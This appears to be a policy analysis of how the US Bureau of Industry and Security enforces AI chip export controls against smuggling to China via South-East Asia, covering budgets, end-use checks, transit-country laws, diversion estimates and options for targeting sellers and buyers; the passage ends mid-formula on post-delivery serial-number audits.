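The 299 positions include analysts as well as agents. The request would add 290 agents and 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

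In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist put BIS's budget at $191 million and argued that enforcement spending had fallen in real terms while the number of rules grew. Congress has since raised the budget by $44 million for fiscal 2026. The administration had asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so BIS got less than 40% of the requested increase.

Congress had not settled the BIS budget for fiscal 2027 by 6 December 2026. The House bill would give BIS the $450 million requested, $215 million more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of 12 November, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), would provide $414 million. According to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies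 at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026), a stopgap law holds most programmes at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, and BIS is not among the listed exceptions. BIS therefore appears to have begun enforcing the November 2026 rule at the previous year's funding level.

Kessler told the committee that enforcement officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had more cases and leads than they could handle. These officials enforce controls on many goods besides chips. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 65 criminal convictions, including cases involving firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. Earlier budget increases also went largely to other work. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS used most of the extra money from 2022 and 2023 for controls on Russia and for a new office that examines foreign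 technology in American supply chains. It also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it would need.

Criminal and civil penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But Cadence, a large American maker of chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Cadence can pay a fine and has a reputation to protect, whereas a front company in Bangkok can close before BIS finds it, so large fines may do little to deter the people behind it.

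### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure for checks after delivery. Analysts go through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments, buyers or destinations. They pass each case to an export control officer, usually a BIS official at an American embassy or consulate. The officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and in the stated use. An analyst then proposes a rating for a supervisor to approve:

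- *Favourable*: the buyer is following the licence and the rules.
- *Unfavourable*: there are signs of a breach, such as diversion or unauthorised use.
- *Unverified*: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the goods.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS had decided on a licence. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped.

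A visit can establish that a building exists, that it has the power and cooling to run AI servers, and that machines are there that day. Counting the machines is not enough, because they may be fake. According to CyberScoop, the defendants in the Supermicro case prepared warehouses full of fake products to fool American officials, though no court has yet tested this allegation. An officer can guard against fakes by comparing serial numbers with the seller's records, but even a perfect match doesn't show that the machines will still be there the following week.

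An export control officer has no right to search a building or seize a server in the host country, but local police can get a warrant, take the servers and question the staff. BIS therefore needs the host government both to let its officer in and to act on what the officer finds. If the government or the buyer keeps the officer out, BIS can rate the check "unverified" and treat the buyer with more suspicion, but it still does not know where the chips are.

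After a failed check, BIS can refer the case to its agents for investigation or put the buyer on an internal watch list, so that officials look more closely at future licence applications. It can also add the company to the Entity List or to its Unverified List, a public register of foreign firms whose good faith it could not confirm. These measures make the next order harder to place, but they do not recover chips that have already gone, and a buyer can avoid them by setting up a company under a new name.

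BIS does not always take even the first of these steps. The Inspector General reviewed 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open. In 23 of them, nobody had carried out the check. In the other 76, analysts had missed the deadline for closing the case, and half of these had been open for more than a year. Because of these delays, 13 cases with bad results had not led to a watch-list entry, and five had not led to an investigation when they should have. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS's software could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each case by hand.

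These checks covered all kinds of goods, and none took place in South-East Asia. They are still relevant to how much new funding would achieve, because most of the delays arose in the office after the visit. Posting more officers abroad would give the same analysts more results to process. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations for closer supervision.

The November rule also shifts work to the licensing staff. Every non-American buyer in the five added countries now needs a licence, and the application is a good time to check whether a new data-centre company is genuine. If 500 applications a year came from these countries and BIS visited a fifth of the applicants before deciding, it would make 100 visits, nearly twice the number of pre-licence checks it made worldwide in fiscal 2025. Licence applications already took 62 days on average in 2025.

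The budget request includes an extra $179 million for enforcement. It also includes the $11.7 million and 38 more engineers and technical experts that Kessler asked for, whose work would include licensing decisions. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* therefore exaggerates slightly when it complains that the request contains nothing to build up licensing and guidance for exporters. Still, if Congress approves both, BIS will be better equipped to investigate suspicious buyers than to respond quickly to legitimate ones.

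### How many officers are near the chips?

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 11 posts for export control officers on its website: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Taipei, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. The list is probably out of date, since Axios reported 12 officers in June 2025 and Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials abroad in July 2026. Kessler did not say where the new ones were.

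By the website's count, two of the eleven posts are in South-East Asia and Taiwan. The Singapore office covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand, according to *ECO*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) web page about the office. The office therefore covers four of the five countries BIS added in November. The fifth is Brazil, and Latin America has no post.

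Export control officers made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620, an average of 135 for each of the 12 officers. Malaysia imported roughly 130,000 GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, enough for about 16,000 eight-chip servers. If those servers were spread across about 160 sites with 100 at each, an officer working at the average rate would need 14 months to visit every site once, and would have no time for the other seven countries or any other product. If each site held 1,000 servers, 16 visits would cover them all.

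One officer could therefore monitor the largest data centres, but would be very unlikely to keep track of resellers. In the Singaporean money-laundering case, for example, an officer tracing the 917 servers would have to find the batch from each of 41 transactions and then identify any later buyers.

Taipei has one post, although nearly all AI chips start out in Taiwan. Nvidia alone earned about $162 billion from data-centre computing products in fiscal 2026. Inspecting more servers in Taiwan would achieve little, because the chips are supposed to be there at that stage. An officer could do more good by asking Taiwanese officials about the foreign buyers named on export papers. The Singapore office would then check whether a buyer in Jakarta, for example, exists.

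In fiscal 2024, BIS made 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong, or about one for every 10,000 of the roughly 1.8 million shipments American companies sent there. In countries where it has no officer, BIS has sometimes relied on staff from the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, whose work includes promoting American exports. In a study of firearms sales, GAO found that BIS had given these staff no guidance and could not be sure they were qualified or impartial.

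### The transit countries' own laws

US export rules apply to AI chips anywhere in the world, but customs officers in Malaysia, for example, enforce Malaysian law. Most countries' export controls grew out of international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of military and dual-use goods. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why these agreements have not kept up with American policy. Adding an item to the Wassenaar lists requires every member, including Russia, to agree, and can take three years. Members have also promised not to aim their controls at any one country. The American AI controls have mostly covered items outside the agreements, so a government that follows only the agreed lists may have no legal ground to stop a shipment that BIS would forbid.

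**Malaysia** has gone further than its neighbours in controlling exports. Teoh reports that anyone exporting American AI chips from the country has needed a permit since July 2025. But Malaysia requires no licence to import the chips, and data centres do not have to tell the government who uses them. The permit system therefore works best against people who declare what they are shipping or happen to be searched. Without a register of arrivals, officials would not know if 100 of 500 imported servers left the country in crates marked as computer parts.

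Chip permits also don't cover the work done on the chips. Baker Botts' *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* describes a Chinese company whose engineers reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained AI models on American chips there and planned to take the results home. The company would not have needed a permit, because no chip left Malaysia.

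**Singapore** has its own list of controlled military and dual-use goods under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002, which Singapore Customs administers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Singapore does not enforce unilateral American controls. In April 2025 the government warned companies not to use Singapore to get round other countries' chip controls (WorldECR, *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns*, 2025), but the warning did not create an offence.

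Mondaq's *The Nvidia Chip Scandal* reports that Singapore's prosecutors charged the first three defendants with fraud by false representation. The supplier's paperwork may prove that the buyer lied, but fraud law is much less useful if nobody deceived the supplier. A Singaporean distributor might truthfully tell Dell that it planned to resell its servers, then sell them to a company that sent them to China. Or the supplier's staff might be part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. False customs declarations are another possible charge, but only if the goods pass through Singapore or someone makes a declaration there. A broker who arranges a shipment from Taiwan to Indonesia may never file one in Singapore.

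**Taiwan** is better placed to enforce export controls than any transit country, because most AI chips pass through its customs before anyone resells them abroad. CSIS found that Taiwan can restrict exports to named foreign buyers, though its powers are narrower than those the US has under its Entity List. Unlike most US allies, Taiwan also has some controls on advanced chips that apply to all of China. Its prosecutors rely largely on forgery and fraud law in server-smuggling cases, so like Singapore's, they have difficulty when the paperwork is accurate and the servers are diverted later.

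Much less is public about **Thailand** and **Indonesia**. Neither country's authorities brought any of the ten known cases. Taiwanese prosecutors described the route through Indonesia, and American court papers revealed the use of Thai customers' names. The absence of cases could mean that Thai and Indonesian officials lack the powers to act, that nobody gave them the evidence, or that they had other priorities. CSIS similarly argues that many US allies could introduce stricter controls under existing law, so their capacity and willingness matter as much as their powers.

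### What governments tell each other

On 12 November 2026, Singapore's authorities said that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during the 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies. They had an incentive to say this, because Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive had just become public and people were asking why the police had given her only a warning. But the dates partly support the complaint, since the American inquiry began in 2024 and Singapore says it did not learn of it until June 2025.

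The American inquiry became a criminal investigation, which may partly explain the silence, since prosecutors often withhold evidence that could warn a suspect or weaken a trial. That is a less convincing reason for telling Singapore almost nothing for a year, because Singaporean police had the power to question Megaspeed's managers, while American agents needed permission even to visit.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no formal request from a foreign authority. Three days later the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made such a request, but that Malaysia would cooperate.

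On 1 December, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Johari said that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country (CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). This weakens the earlier reassurance about Megaspeed's subsidiary, because a government that does not know who imports the chips is unlikely to find credible evidence of where they went.

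Malaysian customs presumably has the names of companies that import computers, but the customs codes do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The sellers know which shipments contain AI servers, and Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers. Since 19 November, BIS should have been receiving much of the information Malaysia wants, through licence applications from non-American buyers and reports on shipments to American ones. Sharing it with Malaysia would cost far less than posting more officers to the region. BIS would have to ask the sellers about chips that arrived before that date.

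Washington has promised closer cooperation. According to BIS's annual report, new trade agreements require several countries to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement. In *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (April 2025), WilmerHale expected the two governments to work together more closely. Singapore's complaint suggests that the Megaspeed investigators had received little of this cooperation. The published descriptions of the agreements also stress what partners must do for the United States, whereas Malaysia and Singapore have been asking the United States for information.

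### Staff, powers or data?

In the United States, a shortage of staff is the main limit on enforcement. BIS has broad legal powers and can demand records from American sellers, but it has more leads than its agents can follow. Based on the audit, BIS seems to need analysts and working software as much as officers abroad.

Malaysia mainly lacks data on which AI servers have been imported. Its customs officers can already seize chips leaving without a permit, and have done so. If they had a register of imported AI servers with serial numbers, they could check the machines in a data centre against it and demand an explanation for any that were missing. Extra BIS officers would be much less useful without that register, because they would not know which buildings to visit or how many servers to expect.

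In Singapore, the law limits enforcement more than resources do. The police have traced complicated sales and charged five people, but they can bring charges only when someone has lied, made a false declaration or handled the proceeds of a crime. A law against knowingly helping to divert AI chips would also cover brokers who tell suppliers the truth. However, Singapore has resisted enforcing other countries' unilateral controls. Better information from Washington would help its police under the laws they already have.

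Taiwan's officials can see the name of a buyer in Indonesia or Japan, but once the servers leave Taiwan, they depend on a foreign government or BIS's office in Singapore to inspect the buyer's premises. The shortage of officers in South-East Asia therefore also limits Taiwan's enforcement on shipments to that region. Too little is known about Thailand and Indonesia to rank their problems, and a joint check of a few large importers in each would be a cheap way to learn more.

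## Would concentrating on a few countries work?

BIS has 25 enforcement officials abroad and has to decide where to send them. Most AI chips go to the United States and need no export licence. A fairly small share goes to *third countries*, meaning countries other than the United States and China. If most diversion runs through a few of those countries, a small number of inspectors could cover much of the risk.

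Import data support the claim that third countries receive a small share of the chips. The evidence that a few of these countries account for most of the diversion is weaker, and comes mainly from court cases and the gap in Malaysia's customs records.

### How many chips leave third countries for China?

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 660,000 of them to China:

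660,000 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 3.3%

This average includes millions of chips in American data centres that were unlikely to be smuggled. Third countries have about 18% of the total, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If all the smuggled chips came from these countries, their diversion rate depends on where the import database counts those chips. If it counts them in the country that first received them, the 3.6 million already includes the 660,000 that were smuggled, and the rate is 18%. If it counts them in China, third countries originally received 4.26 million, and the rate is 15%.

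The 15% figure fits the other data a little better. China obtained very roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 660,000 gives about 9% of the world total, close to the 10% in Epoch AI's import data.

| | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents smuggled | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of all chips | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8% |
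| Share of third-country chips, if the database counts smuggled chips in China | 7% | 15% | 31% |
| Share of third-country chips, if it counts them where they first arrived | 8% | 18% | 44% |

Even at the low end, about one chip in thirteen sent to a third country ended up in China.

The periods don't quite match, because the 18% includes chips delivered in 2026 while the smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025. Third countries probably had a larger share before 2026, perhaps 22%, which would lower the median rate to between 13% and 15%.

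Some chips also went to China straight from the United States, as prosecutors allege in Operation Gatekeeper. If a quarter of the smuggled chips went that way, the diversion rate would be about 14% for third countries and about 1% for the United States. A chip in a third country would still be 12 times as likely to be diverted as one in the United States.

The average also covers very different buyers. Microsoft, for example, is unlikely to sell its Malaysian servers to a broker. If American companies own half of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents in third countries and lose none of them to smuggling, the median rate for all other buyers would be between 27% and 37%. At the high end of the smuggling range, it would be between 47% and 89%, which is hard to believe for a market that includes banks, universities and telephone companies. Either American companies own less than half of these chips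 or the high end of the range is too high.

Even at a rate of 15% per chip, inspectors might find problems at fewer than 15 of every 100 sites, because two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. But a few visits could cover a lot of hardware. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed was South-East Asia's largest importer of Nvidia equipment. If all its reported imports had the mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for the missing ones, they came to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total in third countries.

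### Choosing between third countries

BIS had no reason to send export inspectors to data centres in Virginia, so the low rate in the United States does not help it choose between Malaysia and India. For that it needs to estimate how much a given inspection effort would find in each country:

diverted chips found = chips received × share diverted × chance that a check finds the diversion

The numbers below are for two invented countries.

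| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips received | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share diverted | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that a check finds it | 30% | 50% |
| Diverted chips found | 6,000 | 20,000 |

Country A imports five times as many chips, but inspectors would find more than three times as many diverted chips in Country B. If Country B then stopped cooperating and the chance of finding a diversion there fell to 10%, inspectors would find only 4,000 diverted chips there and would find more in Country A. Country B would still be losing twice as many chips to diversion, so BIS would have a stronger reason to require licences for it.

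Governments can also raise the chance of finding a diversion. CNA reported that Malaysian officials lack proper records of chip customers. If Washington gave them a list of importers that raised the chance from 20% to 40%, it would help as much as doubling the number of officers.

The calculation should compare what the next visit would achieve in each country. Officers will visit the largest or most suspicious sites first, so they will find less on later visits. Once officers have visited those sites in Country B, they may do more good in Country A. This is a reason to cover several countries even when one clearly has the worst problem.

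The share of chips diverted is the hardest number to estimate, because past cases partly reflect where investigators looked. If BIS sends more officers to the same places, they will find more cases there, which will seem to justify sending even more officers.

Random checks would help break this cycle, but they can only distinguish between countries with very different diversion rates. With 40 checks in each country, inspectors would expect to find about eight diverted servers where the rate is 20% and about one where it is 2%. To reliably tell a 5% rate from a 3% rate, they would need roughly 1,500 checks in each country. BIS completed 1,840 checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, across all products. BIS could probably learn whether Thailand has a serious problem, but not whether Thailand's problem is slightly worse than Indonesia's.

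### Would smugglers move elsewhere?

Smugglers may respond to a crackdown in one country by using another. Economists and criminologists call this *displacement*, and its effect on the total can be written as

reduction in smuggling = share passing through the targeted countries × share stopped there × (1 − share of the stopped trade that reappears elsewhere)

Suppose 80% of smuggling passes through the targeted countries and enforcement stops half of it. If a quarter of the stopped trade moves to other countries, total smuggling falls by 30%. If three-quarters moves, total smuggling falls by only 10%, even though the same inspectors make the same seizures.

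Some trade may have shifted to Malaysia after the October 2023 rule, which required licences for the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam but not for Malaysia. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Taiwanese trade figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

Buyers who could no longer get chips easily in Dubai or Hanoi may have turned to Malaysia. But demand for AI servers was rising almost everywhere, and Johor had begun attracting Chinese tenants before the rule. The figures also cover every kind of computer and only three individual months, the last of which came when buyers were stocking up ahead of the Diffusion Rule. Taiwan's exports to Vietnam and the Emirates over the same period would help distinguish displacement from rising demand. Displacement would be a likely explanation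 if those exports stalled while exports to Malaysia soared, but demand would explain more of the increase if all three rose together.

Malaysia's export permits, which began in July 2025, offer another test of whether smugglers move to other countries. The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records is a total for 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show whether the gap shrank after the permits began. If it did, and similar gaps opened for Thailand or Indonesia, that would be fairly strong evidence that smugglers had moved.

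Individual cases show that this activity can move between countries. The alleged Taiwanese scheme used direct shipments as well as separate routes through Indonesia and Japan. Tom's Hardware describes a remote-access case in which a Malaysian company asked a Chinese client to register locally after Singapore became stricter.

Smugglers can also react faster than regulators. While the US government blocked the H20 from April to July 2025, smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, which Epoch AI estimates was about 24,000 chips. Demand on the illicit market seemed to fall at first when the block ended. Supply shifted between legal and illegal channels rather than between countries, but the shift took only months. BIS set its country groups in October 2023 and made the five additions three years later, in November 2026.

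The cost of an extra stop would not deter many smugglers. Smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $400,000 server brings in an extra $200,000 to $400,000, far more than the cost of another flight. Smugglers would have more trouble finding a country where a large order looks ordinary.

### An early list of likely countries

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) compared 16 countries that smugglers might use. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, came out in October 2023, shortly before BIS extended its licence requirement that month. They assumed that smugglers were unlikely to go through Western countries and gave each of the 16 separate rough ratings for how easily a smuggler could buy chips there without attracting attention and how easily the chips could then reach China.

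For buying, they gave most weight to ordinary demand for AI chips, followed by weak rule of law, a government that was neutral or friendly towards China, and a Chinese-speaking population. For shipping, they looked first at a country's ports and cargo airports and its existing electronics exports to China. Six of their ten most likely countries were in South-East Asia: Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines. The other four were Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

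The list has held up well. The ten known cases involve seven places outside the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong, counting those that appear only in the paperwork. All but Japan are among the 16 on the list. Grunewald and Aird made the list before most of the cases came to light, so it is better evidence than one drawn up in 2026 would be. Still, many of their choices were large trading centres near China that any investigator would have thought to check.

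They were much less successful at predicting quantities. They estimated that smugglers aiming for large volumes and facing no new countermeasures could get 5,500 chips into China in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000 chips, about 50 times their central estimate.

BIS now requires licences for seven of the ten, including four of the five countries it added in November 2026. The fifth, Brazil, was among the 16 but not the ten, because Grunewald and Aird rated it only "maybe" for both buying and shipping.

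BIS has put a country-based licence requirement on all of the ten except India, the Philippines and Taiwan. India looks the most useful to a smuggler, since Grunewald and Aird thought chips would be easy to buy there and it already appears in two sets of suspicious trade records. Mexico had the same ratings as Brazil in 2023, but it has since become a leading exporter of AI servers, so a large order there would attract less attention. Japan is another possibility.

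Smuggling would probably not move entirely to other countries, because many of them would be poor substitutes. Grunewald and Aird judged that smugglers could feasibly ship chips to China from Kazakhstan and Pakistan, but could not feasibly buy large numbers there, because an order for thousands of servers would look odd. Concentrating enforcement on the region's main data-centre markets could therefore force smugglers to place smaller orders in less convenient places, even if it did not stop them.

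The November rule had been in force for only 17 days by 6 December, so customs services could not yet have published figures for a full month under it. Any shift could also be hard for BIS to see. It will receive licence applications and shipment reports for the five added countries, but a new company in Manila with no declared Chinese parent can order servers without either, so the seller would notice the order before BIS did.

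BIS can add the Philippines or India to the list if smugglers move there, and it has warned of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. That threat could reduce displacement if it led a neighbouring government to tighten its controls early. But Grunewald and Aird point out that smugglers can set up a new shell company in days, while investigators may take years to expose one.

### Should BIS require a licence everywhere?

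If AI chip exports to every country required a licence, smugglers could not avoid the requirement by moving to another country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the Diffusion Rule included a worldwide licence requirement. BIS never enforced the rule, so it provides no evidence of how much smuggling such a requirement would prevent.

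The cost to lawful buyers depends heavily on how common smugglers are among the applicants. Suppose BIS reviews 1,000 applications, correctly refuses 80% of those from smugglers and wrongly refuses 5% of the others:

| Smugglers among the applicants | Smugglers refused | Lawful buyers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 120 | about 43 |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 |

If 15% of applicants were smugglers, reviewers would stop nearly three smugglers for every lawful buyer they wrongly refused, but if only 1% were, they would refuse about six lawful buyers for every smuggler they stopped. These percentages are invented, but any review that makes mistakes would wrongly refuse more lawful buyers per smuggler stopped where smugglers are rarer. A worldwide requirement would bring in many applications from places with little smuggling, and reviewing them would take staff away from suspicious applications.

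Exceptions can reduce this burden, but smugglers can use them too. The Diffusion Rule would have placed few limits on 18 partner countries, including Japan and Taiwan, which both appear in the alleged routes. It would also have let each company buy about 1,700 H100s a year outside the national caps, so ten shell companies could have bought about 17,000 a year. Small orders through many shell companies were one of the two main smuggling methods that Grunewald and Aird described in 2023.

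One benefit of worldwide licensing is that BIS would learn who was buying chips in every country, even if it approved nearly all the applications. But BIS could get much of the same information by requiring a report on every shipment, as it now does for American buyers in the five added countries, and requiring licences only in the places with the most diversion. Reports would not give officials a chance to stop a sale, but they would show when an unknown company started buying chips in India.

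### What does a country list cost?

A short list of countries leaves most of the world's buyers alone, so the economic costs fall on a few places. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

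Teoh's article appeared on 13 November 2026, three days before BIS filed the rule, so the rule itself cannot have caused those delays. Lenders were probably reacting to the smuggling investigations and the prospect of new controls. A different policy might have spared Malaysia some of this damage, but not all.

A country list also gives companies an incentive to build in unlisted countries. The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the exemptions could favour American cloud companies over other operators in Thailand. A Thai company cannot change its nationality, but a Japanese company planning a data centre in Bangkok could avoid the country-based requirement by building in Osaka instead. A worldwide rule without exceptions would remove that incentive, because the company would need a licence in both cities.

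The diplomatic harm is harder to compare. Morrison Foerster notes that allied governments protested the Diffusion Rule. The November list affects far fewer governments, but it publicly names them as diversion risks, and they could reasonably resent that more than a rule that applied to everyone.

Diplomacy can also affect a country's place on such lists. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from the missile-technology group D:4 to A:5, a group of favoured partners, but kept most of the country's licence requirements for AI chips. BIS cited the "close U.S.-UAE military and commercial partnership" and the country's commitment to effective export controls. The prospect of better treatment may encourage other governments to improve their controls. But when BIS gives partnership as a reason for a country's status, outsiders cannot use it as a simple measure of smuggling risk.

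### Could BIS do without a country list?

The headquarters rule for Chinese companies already applies without a list of destinations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig stresses that exporters cannot rely on the delivery address alone. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by moving a branch from Malaysia to the Philippines. The data-centre control of November 2026 also applies worldwide. Neither control requires a licence for a bank in Bangkok that buys chips for its own use.

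The case for relying entirely on such rules is strong for buyers that admit to being Chinese, but weaker for front companies, because the seller may not know who is behind them. Under a country-based licence requirement, a front company in Malaysia has to convince BIS as well as the seller, and BIS can compare the application with intelligence reports or visit the buyer before the chips leave Taiwan.

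How much the new licence requirement adds depends on whether officials do more than read the forms. A front company that has already lied to Dell will probably lie to BIS, which makes very few checks on buyers before deciding on licences. If BIS approves Malaysian applications on the paperwork alone, the requirement will delay lawful buyers and may stop few smugglers. Visiting unfamiliar buyers before approval would make the delay easier to justify.

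In 2023, Grunewald and Aird were also cautious about country-based licensing. They were confident that Congress should give BIS more money, but thought that a licence requirement for key third countries and programmes to verify buyers in South-East Asia both needed further study.

The case for concentrating on a few countries is stronger for inspections than for licences, because a mistake does less harm and is easier to correct. BIS's officer in Singapore already covers the Philippines and could spend a week visiting new buyers in Manila without changing the law or delaying anyone's order. If the visits turned up nothing, BIS would have lost a week of one officer's time. Adding the Philippines to the licensing list by mistake would hold up every non-American buyer there until BIS changed the rule again.

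## Should enforcement target firms and chips rather than countries?

BIS could focus enforcement on companies that sell AI chips, buyers that cannot show where their chips are, or the chips themselves, rather than on particular countries. It would then depend less on guessing which transit country smugglers will use next.

### Making sellers check their customers

BIS can supervise Nvidia and a handful of large server makers at the start of the supply chain more easily than hundreds of resellers at the end.

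US rules already require sellers to act on a *red flag*, a sign that goods may be going to a forbidden buyer or place. The seller must get a satisfactory explanation before shipping. Red flags for AI chips include a buyer with no history in computing or a data centre without enough electricity for the order. If a seller ignores a red flag and the chips go to China, BIS can use that as evidence that the seller knew.

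This duty suits some of the known cases better than others. A property company in Florida and an Indian pharmaceutical company were odd buyers of AI servers. The Aperia companies in Singapore were in the business of buying servers, so their orders would have looked ordinary. A seller would have had to check where the servers were after delivery to catch the lies the companies allegedly told about the end user.

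*Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the Nvidia chief executive's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, says that a global team evaluates potential sales, investigates customers and looks for red flags. Nvidia has added a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. The court cases give some idea of what other sellers check. Supermicro had compliance staff approve sales and audited at least one buyer's stock. The Singaporean charges indicate that Supermicro and Dell obtained statements from buyers about who would use the servers.

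US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling, according to Dent's *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026). A New York Times investigation found that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs that its technology was reaching China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. That defence is narrow, because the export rules' test of "knowledge" also covers awareness of a high probability of diversion.

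Huang also said that Nvidia sells to computer companies, which sell to data centres and cloud companies, with "sources of leakages" along the way, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (2026). This is a fair point about resales that Nvidia never sees, but Nvidia could require server makers to report who receives their machines, and could refuse to supply those that don't.

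The financial incentive to check is weak. A seller profits from a suspicious order straight away, while a penalty may come years later or not at all. US law generally caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was at that level, by Fortune's figures. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of sales. Looking only at the money, it would lose by taking suspicious orders if

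chance of a penalty × 2 > 0.5

or in other words, if the chance of a penalty is above 25%. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of chip smuggling comes to light at all, and BIS would also have to prove that the seller broke the rules. In the ten known cases, officials have charged employees, brokers and smaller companies, but no chipmaker or large server maker. Sellers also have their reputations and export privileges to consider, so the calculation exaggerates the temptation. Still, it suggests that higher penalties would help only if BIS also brought more cases against sellers. If Congress doubled the cap, the break-even chance would fall to 12.5%.

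Stricter duties could include a visit after every large delivery, or a rule that nobody who earns a commission on a sale may approve it. In the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases, prosecutors accuse people who worked for the sellers. The commission rule would address that weakness, while requiring more paperwork from buyers does little if the person reviewing it is part of the scheme.

Colleagues may notice such a scheme before investigators do. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward and legally protect people who report export violations to BIS. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The vote was unanimous, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

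The Singaporean fraud investigation is some evidence for this approach, because it began with an anonymous tip. Rewards could also be large. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in major cases. At 10%, a tip leading to the Applied Materials penalty would have earned about $25 million. But a reward drawn from penalties is worth little if the smuggler is a front company with no money, and US law can do little to protect an employee in Johor from losing their job.

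Relying on a few sellers also gives those sellers more influence over enforcement. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Kessler, the head of BIS. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". The account doesn't show that Nvidia changed the outcome, but a small reseller probably wouldn't get permission to contact the investigators.

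### Making buyers account for their chips

BIS could also look for buyers whose orders are out of proportion to their business. A company a few months old that wants 5,000 servers is worth inspecting. But Aolani, ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia, was just over two years old when it planned a 26-fold expansion, and no authority has accused it of smuggling. A test based on age and order size would flag honest start-ups as well as front companies, so being flagged is a better reason to inspect a buyer than to refuse a sale. Smugglers could avoid being flagged by starting small or by buying an established company.

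An audit after delivery is more direct. The auditor takes the seller's list of serial numbers, picks some at random and asks the buyer to produce those servers. Choosing from the seller's list is essential, because an auditor who chooses from the machines in the room will never pick a missing one. If a share *m* of the servers is missing and the auditor picks *n*, the chance of catching at least one missing server is about

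1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

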